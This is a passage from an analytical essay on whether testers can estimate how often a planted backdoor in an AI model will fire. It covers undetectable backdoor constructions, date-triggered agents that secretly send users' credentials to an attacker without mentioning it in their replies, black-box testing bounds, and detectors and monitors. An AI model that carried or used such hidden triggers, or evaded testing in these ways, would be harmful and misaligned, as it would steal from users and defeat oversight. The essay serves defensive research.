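- **Detection.** Any efficient detector has an AUC of practically 0.5 on a mixture of honest and backdoored networks.
- **Inversion.** A search that found working triggers in the backdoored networks but not in the honest ones would be a detector, so no efficient search can do this. It could still find weaknesses that both kinds of network share.
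- **Estimation.** Triggers must be vanishingly rare under D, since a tester could otherwise notice the failures by running the network. An estimate that ignores the backdoor therefore has a tiny additive error. But no efficient estimator can reliably give different answers for the two kinds of network. If the true probabilities were zero and 10^-100, it couldn't be accurate in ratio for both.

A defender facing such a backdoor can therefore succeed at only one of the three tasks, estimation, and only by using a measure that makes the backdoor irrelevant.

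*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the white-box proof covers networks with a single hidden layer and weights from a known random distribution. Other researchers have extended the guarantee to arbitrary networks and language models using indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs that is still impractical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) reports extending it to modern image classifiers without obfuscation. In one test, the trigger made a classifier label ships as trucks 93% of the time, compared with 33% for a clean classifier, while overall accuracy fell from 94% to 91%.

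A buyer can block some of these attacks without detecting a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the buyer supply the random numbers and require a proof that the supplier ran the agreed training procedure. This works when the supplier provides only computing power, but it is much harder to apply when the buyer also relies on the supplier to decide how to train the model.

The supplier plants each of these backdoors by changing the model directly or controlling the random numbers used in training, not by ordinary poisoning. Kaneko's theorem shows that poisoned labels alone can't produce a rule that is equally hard to learn, so a company worried about poisoned text from the web faces a weaker attacker than a bank with a dishonest supplier. But the theorem is about reconstructing the rule from labelled examples, so it doesn't guarantee that the company can detect the backdoor or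 find the first example of a trigger.

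## How the answer depends on which inputs are counted

Even a defender who knows a model's exact trigger and how reliably it works must decide which inputs to count before calculating the firing rate. So far, the three-token model has mostly received random tokens, which real users don't type. The table adds two other input distributions for the same model.

| Input distribution D | Trigger frequency f | Firing rate fa | Firings at 2.5 billion prompts a day |
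|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random tokens | 8 × 10^-15 | 7.9 × 10^-15 | One in 139 years |
| A usage log with the trigger in one prompt in ten million | 10^-7 | 9.9 × 10^-8 | About 250 a day |
| Traffic in which one prompt in 10,000 comes from someone who knows the trigger and uses it | 10^-4 | 9.9 × 10^-5 | About 250,000 a day |

A detector should flag the model in all three rows, and a search should return the same three tokens. The firing rate rises by a factor of about 12 billion from the first row to the last, although the model hasn't changed. In the last row, people who type the trigger by accident cause only about a thousandth of the firings. The number of other firings depends on how many people know the trigger, so even a perfect analysis of the model would give only the 0.99.

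The dispute is over whether a tester can specify a useful D when the person who planted the trigger may know, or even decide, when it will appear. Nobody disputes that the failure probability p has a definite value once somebody specifies D. *Low probability estimation in language models*, a problem statement on the Alignment Forum, takes D as given, along with the model and the failure test.

Hilton says that tiny probabilities matter mainly because they can rise a lot when the inputs change. But if so, a low estimate on the tester's inputs isn't very reassuring. When someone raised this at his talk, Hilton replied that adversarial training has the same problem, since its testers also have to think of plausible situations. He wasn't sure this was a good answer.

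### Triggers that depend on the date

A date trigger can be absent from every test input and present in every later one. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) measured this with AI agents that run commands on a user's computer. The agents have a backdoor that activates when the system date reaches 2026. Once it activates, the agents still carry out the user's request but also run a command that sends the user's credentials to an attacker.

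The researchers gave six versions of the agent the same 1,000 requests twice, changing only the year in the system message. The backdoor fired on 99.6% to 99.9% of the requests dated 2026, and on 0% to 0.6% of those with earlier dates. No reply to the user mentioned the extra command. The larger agents scored about as well as the original model across 18 benchmarks.

One version never fired on requests dated before 2026 but fired on 99.7% of those dated 2026. After 1,000 of the earlier requests without a failure, a tester could conclude with 95% confidence that the failure probability was below 0.3%. This bound would hold for requests dated before 2026 but not for those dated 2026. Testing more of the earlier requests would have made the tester more confident in the bound without revealing the later failures.

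The other five versions fired on two to six of the 1,000 earlier requests. A tester who inspected every command might have noticed this, but one who read only the replies would not have.

The tester could also change the date. If a backdoor fired only when the year was 2026, and the test drew the year at random from a list of 20 that included 2026, about 5% of the test requests would set it off. The tester would only need to suspect that the date might matter, without knowing the trigger. Changing the date is easy when it is a line in the system message. It is harder in Hilton's example of a model with a backdoor that fires in 2032, because that model infers the date from news in its input.

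### Ways of choosing the inputs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) suggests adding noise to the training data, which spreads D over a wider range of inputs. With enough noise, D becomes uniform and includes every possible trigger. ARC acknowledges that the failing inputs in such a distribution may be unrealistic and include only a small part of those that matter in practice. It still thinks making failures rarer on random inputs might make them rarer in use.

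Noise can produce a trigger, but usually very rarely. Suppose a tester takes requests dated 2025 and replaces each token with a random one 1% of the time. If the last digit of the year is a separate token and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the year becomes 2026 in one request in five million. A sample of 65,536 requests would almost certainly not include 2026, whereas drawing the year from the list of 20 would produce it over 3,000 times. If a prompt has none of the three-token trigger's tokens in place, this noise would produce all three with probability 8 × 10^-21, a million times less often than uniformly random tokens would.

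ARC also proposes treating a red team's procedure as D. The team might have an AI system alter existing prompts, or write new ones that look like opportunities to cause harm.

This D contains only inputs that the procedure can produce. If the team's program varies names, places and years but never adds odd strings of tokens, the three-token trigger has probability zero under D. Even a perfect estimator would then return the background rate, and the team would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

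A tester can also state how many users are attackers. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, do this for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. They assume that a fraction η of the users are attackers and that everyone else causes practically no violations, so

Pr(jailbreak) ≈ η × Pr(jailbreak given an attack).

To measure the second factor, they had one language model attack another over up to 20 turns, while a third model judged the replies. About 5% to 25% of the attacks worked. If one user in 1,000 is an attacker, the overall rate is between 5 × 10^-5 and 2.5 × 10^-4. SCARCE estimates such rates by multilevel splitting, like GA-AMLS, but moves through the levels using a score based on the judge's activations.

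For values of η from one in 1,000 to one in ten, the best version's estimates differed from the reference rates by 2.6% on average. The reference rates were uncertain by about 28%, so the experiment can't show that SCARCE is accurate to within a few per cent. When the researchers switched to another type of attack without recalibrating, the error was about 42%. Recalibrating with labelled examples of the new attacks reduced it to 2.93%.

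Wang and colleagues acknowledge that multiplying by η only rescales the answer and doesn't model how users behave. They considered the public collections of harmful requests too small to build a realistic model of users. The tester also has to choose η, and doubling it doubles the answer.

For a planted trigger, the second factor would be wrong too. Automated attackers that didn't know the three tokens would almost never try them in the right order, so the product would be close to zero. If the attackers knew them, the product would be 0.99η. The method would miss the backdoor unless the tester had already found the trigger.

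A tester who has the trigger can report the failure probability for a range of η values instead of choosing one. For the three-token model with the usage log, deliberate firings outnumber accidental ones once more than about one prompt in ten million comes from someone who knows the trigger. The company could then judge whether attackers are likely to send that large a share of prompts.

The tester could also search for the D with the highest failure probability, as ARC proposes to do during training. If the search could consider every distribution, it would end with one that produces only prompts containing the trigger, and p would equal the attack success rate. Finding this distribution is the same task as trigger inversion. The search is a separate task only if the tester restricts it to certain distributions, and the attacker can then try to choose a trigger that is extremely rare under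 all of them.

### What testers can learn from queries

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves limits on what testers can learn when they see only a model's outputs. The proofs compare a safe model with a backdoored one that behaves identically on every input without the trigger. They use four quantities:

- **ε** is the probability that a test input contains the trigger.
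- **δ** is the same probability for inputs in real use.
- **m** is the number of test queries.
- **L** is how much higher the average loss is on inputs with the trigger than on others. If a failure counts as 1 and everything else as 0, L is a − b.

The first bound applies when the tester draws inputs at random from the test distribution. Whatever method the tester uses to estimate the risk in real use, the expected error for at least one of the two models is at least

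(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

The second factor is the probability that none of the m queries contains the trigger. When that happens, both models have given identical answers, so the tester must return the same estimate for both. Their true risks differ by at least δL, so no single estimate can be close to both. (The fraction could be a half, but the proof settles for a quarter.)

Suppose a tester runs a million prompts from the usage log on the three-token model, which is then deployed on the traffic in the last row of the table. Then ε is 10^-7, δ is 10^-4 and L is 0.99. The tester has about a 90% chance of never seeing the trigger, and the bound is 2.2 × 10^-5, more than 200 times the firing rate on the log. If a date trigger appears in no test input and in every later one, ε is 0 and δ is 1, so the bound is L/4 no matter how many queries the tester makes.

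The second bound allows the tester to choose each query after seeing the earlier answers:

(εL/4)(1 − mε).

Srivastava imagines a function that assigns every possible input a random-looking number between 0 and 1, and a backdoor that fires when that number is below ε. Each new query has probability ε of triggering the backdoor, and earlier answers don't help predict which inputs will trigger it. The bound contains ε rather than δ because triggers scattered this way are, on average, equally common under every distribution.

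The second bound is less informative about real backdoors. If ε is 10^-7 and the tester makes a million queries, the bound is about 2.2 × 10^-8, which is smaller than the firing rate. It also assumes that the backdoor gives a search no clues to the trigger, but some of the backdoors that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested fired on a single token from the trigger. Srivastava notes that these are worst-case constructions and that ordinary trained models need not behave like them.

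Srivastava also calculates how many random queries a tester needs to see the trigger once. The average is 1/ε, and 95% confidence takes about ln(20)/ε. If the trigger appears in one test input in 1,000 (ε = 0.001), the average is 1,000 queries and 95% confidence takes about 2,996. For the usage log, 95% confidence would take about 30 million queries.

The difference between testing and use is largest with a cryptographic backdoor. Each input has two parts, and the model misbehaves if a secret one-way function turns the second part into the first. Someone with a secret key can calculate the right second part for any first part, so every input in use can contain the trigger. If each part has 128 bits, a random test input contains it with probability 2^-128, or about 3 × 10^-39. An efficient tester who sees only the outputs can't distinguish the backdoored model from a safe one noticeably better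 than by guessing.

This fails if the tester can run the one-way function forwards, because the tester could then pick any second part and calculate the first. Someone who found the function in the model's weights could do this. Goldwasser and colleagues' signature backdoor is more secure in this respect, because reading the weights doesn't help anyone produce a trigger.

### Access to the model's internals

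Srivastava also considers a tester with a probe, a classifier that reads the model's internals and judges whether the current input contains the trigger. The probe's quality, γ, is the share of triggered inputs it flags plus the share of other inputs it passes, minus 1. The result is that the tester can estimate the risk to within e, with probability at least 1 − h, using

(18 / (γ²e²)) × ln(12/h)

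inputs from real use and as many from the test distribution. A probe that is right on 90% of each kind of input has a γ of 0.8. To get within one percentage point with 95% confidence, the tester would need about 1.5 million inputs of each kind.

The proof contains a mistake, so these numbers aren't reliable. Its formula for correcting the probe's errors works in general only when the probe flags half of the inputs. For example, if 10% of inputs contain the trigger and the model fails on exactly those, the formula with the 90% probe gives a risk of about 1.2% instead of 10%.

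Even with a corrected formula, the tester would still need inputs from real use. Srivastava calculates that substituting other inputs adds an error of up to τL, where τ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Logs from 2025 and requests dated 2026 have no dates in common, so τ is 1 and the extra error can be as large as L. A probe might still detect the trigger when it appeared, but the tester couldn't use the probe to estimate how often that would happen.

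### Triggers that testers can't produce

Some triggers are impractical to include in a test even when the tester knows exactly what condition activates the backdoor. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a model that acts catastrophically when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. The model can check proposed factors with one multiplication, but testers who can't factor the number can't write a prompt that contains its factors.

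Randomising the details doesn't help here. The number has two prime factors of 1,024 bits each, so a random 1,024-bit number is one of them with probability about 10^-308. A perfect estimator would return a value about that small, and training the model to reduce it would have no practical effect. In the discussion below Matolcsi's post *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, an ARC researcher lists estimates that get "lost in the noise" among the most serious objections.

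ARC's answer is to let D include distributions that nobody can feasibly sample from. "Prompts that contain the factors of RSA-2048" is a precise description, and under that D the trigger frequency is 1. Hilton suggests the same for hash functions, defining D as the inputs whose hash begins with a long string of zeros. Importance sampling couldn't use such a description because it has to produce actual inputs. An estimator that worked from the model's structure might be able to, but nobody seems to have demonstrated one on a trained language model.

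The tester would still have to think of RSA-2048. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) concedes that its ways of choosing D won't catch every deceptive model, since a model might misbehave only on an input that the testers don't know about or can't produce. The trigger could be based on a cryptographic puzzle that the model expects somebody to solve, or on the model's own prediction about the future. For these cases, ARC hopes to understand the inputs "as well as the AI system" does.

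This reply works better for a model with plans of its own than for one with a planted trigger. The three-token model responds to its trigger, but it contains no information about whether the attacker will type those tokens tomorrow, which only the attacker knows. An estimator could use everything in the model and still not determine which row of the table applies.

### Formal inputs and real ones

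In Matolcsi's example of untrue, unnecessary and unkind prompts, the estimate also depends on how often these properties occur together in what people write. ARC's formal results avoid this problem by fixing the input distribution in advance. The matching sampling principle uses uniformly random bits, and the results for simple networks use numbers drawn from a normal distribution.

Fixing D is a normal way to start on a hard mathematical problem, but it leaves out what matters most for backdoors, an adversary searching for a dangerous D. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) includes such an adversary in its training plan, but not in the formal principle. The principle requires the estimator to be accurate only on average over random contexts, because ARC says that requiring accuracy in every context would be too demanding. If the context were the three-token model's prompt, only one context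 in 125 trillion would contain the trigger, so an estimator could be completely wrong about that context and still have excellent average accuracy.

ARC points out that a generative model can turn random inputs into realistic ones. To study how a classifier handles pictures of animals, for example, one could feed random noise to an image generator, pass its pictures to the classifier, and treat the two as a single network. The inputs to that network are uniformly random, so the formal principle applies.

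But this makes the estimate depend on the generator. A generator trained on requests from 2025 might almost never produce a request dated 2026, and a generator supplied by the attacker could leave out the trigger. A reply in the discussion below *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* objects that using a generator just "passes the buck", because the generator has learned from real data and somebody then has to explain what it learned.

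Matolcsi argued there that ARC couldn't postpone the question of facts about the world that have no deeper explanation, such as "Obama" following "Barack". After talking to others, an ARC researcher largely agreed. The researcher could find only one application that might avoid these facts, which was estimating the probability of a formally defined catastrophe on a formally defined distribution. They didn't find it "especially compelling", partly because it applied to so few cases and partly because even a formal event might depend on facts the model had learned from real data.

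By 2026, an ARC researcher was describing a more definite plan in the same discussion. ARC would first learn facts about the data, preferring simple ones, and then explain the network's behaviour by taking those facts as given. It could take "Obama follows Barack" as given because that is simple, but not "This model always behaves well", which is about as complicated as the model itself and is one of the things ARC wants to explain. The facts would have to cover at least everything the model could have learned about its environment.

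This plan could improve the estimate for Matolcsi's example, since the facts might include how often unkind prompts are also untrue. ARC hasn't tested it and is concentrating first on networks whose inputs need no facts about the world. Even if the plan works, its only information about the future will come from past data. That data could show that the year in the system message goes up by one every January, which would help with a simple date trigger, but it would not reveal that an attacker plans to send three particular tokens.

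### Whether detection avoids the problem

A correct verdict on whether a model is backdoored stays correct when the inputs change. If a buyer had correctly identified one of the SilentCall agents as backdoored in 2025, that verdict would still have been right in 2026, while a failure probability measured on requests from 2025 would not. This is an advantage when the attacker controls the timing.

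But a detector relies on assumptions about the backdoor. Srivastava lists several kinds of detector that a worst-case trigger would defeat. Some look for triggered inputs that form a separate group in the model's activations. Others look for a recognisable pattern in the weights or test whether small changes to an input stop the trigger from working. Neural Cleanse assumes the trigger is a small patch, and the detectors in TrojAI were sensitive to the kind of trigger in the models they were trained on. An attacker who knows the assumption can choose a backdoor that violates it, just as one who knows D can choose a trigger that D rarely produces.

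SilentCall gives some evidence of how much this matters in practice. Pallakonda and colleagues tested several ways to detect it without knowing the trigger, including comparing the agent's weights with those of a harmless model trained by the same recipe. The comparison worked, but an ordinary user couldn't do it because it requires the recipe and the means to train another model.

Another method is to raise the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At a temperature of 1.2, one version of the agent ran the malicious command on 1.28% of requests dated before 2026, compared with 0.3% when it always chose the most likely word. A tester who could recognise the command would therefore see it more often, without entering the right date. This works only if the backdoor sometimes fires without its trigger. Another version did so about half as often at the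 same temperature, and a different backdoor might never do so.

The third method was a run-time monitor that checked each command before the agent ran it. Among 10,007 commands, it caught every malicious one and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones. The malicious commands were all the same command in different conversations, so the test doesn't show how well the monitor would catch other malicious commands.

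A monitor of this kind works without a prediction of which inputs will arrive, because it checks what the agent does with each one. But a buyer can't use it to decide in advance whether to trust the agent. A company could use a detector before it accepts the agent and a monitor afterwards. It would still need to estimate how often the backdoor might fire to decide, for example, whether missing one malicious command in 1,000 is acceptable. For a date trigger, the company should base that estimate on the day when every request contains the trigger. If the agent handled a million requests that day, a monitor with that miss rate would let about 1,000 malicious commands through.
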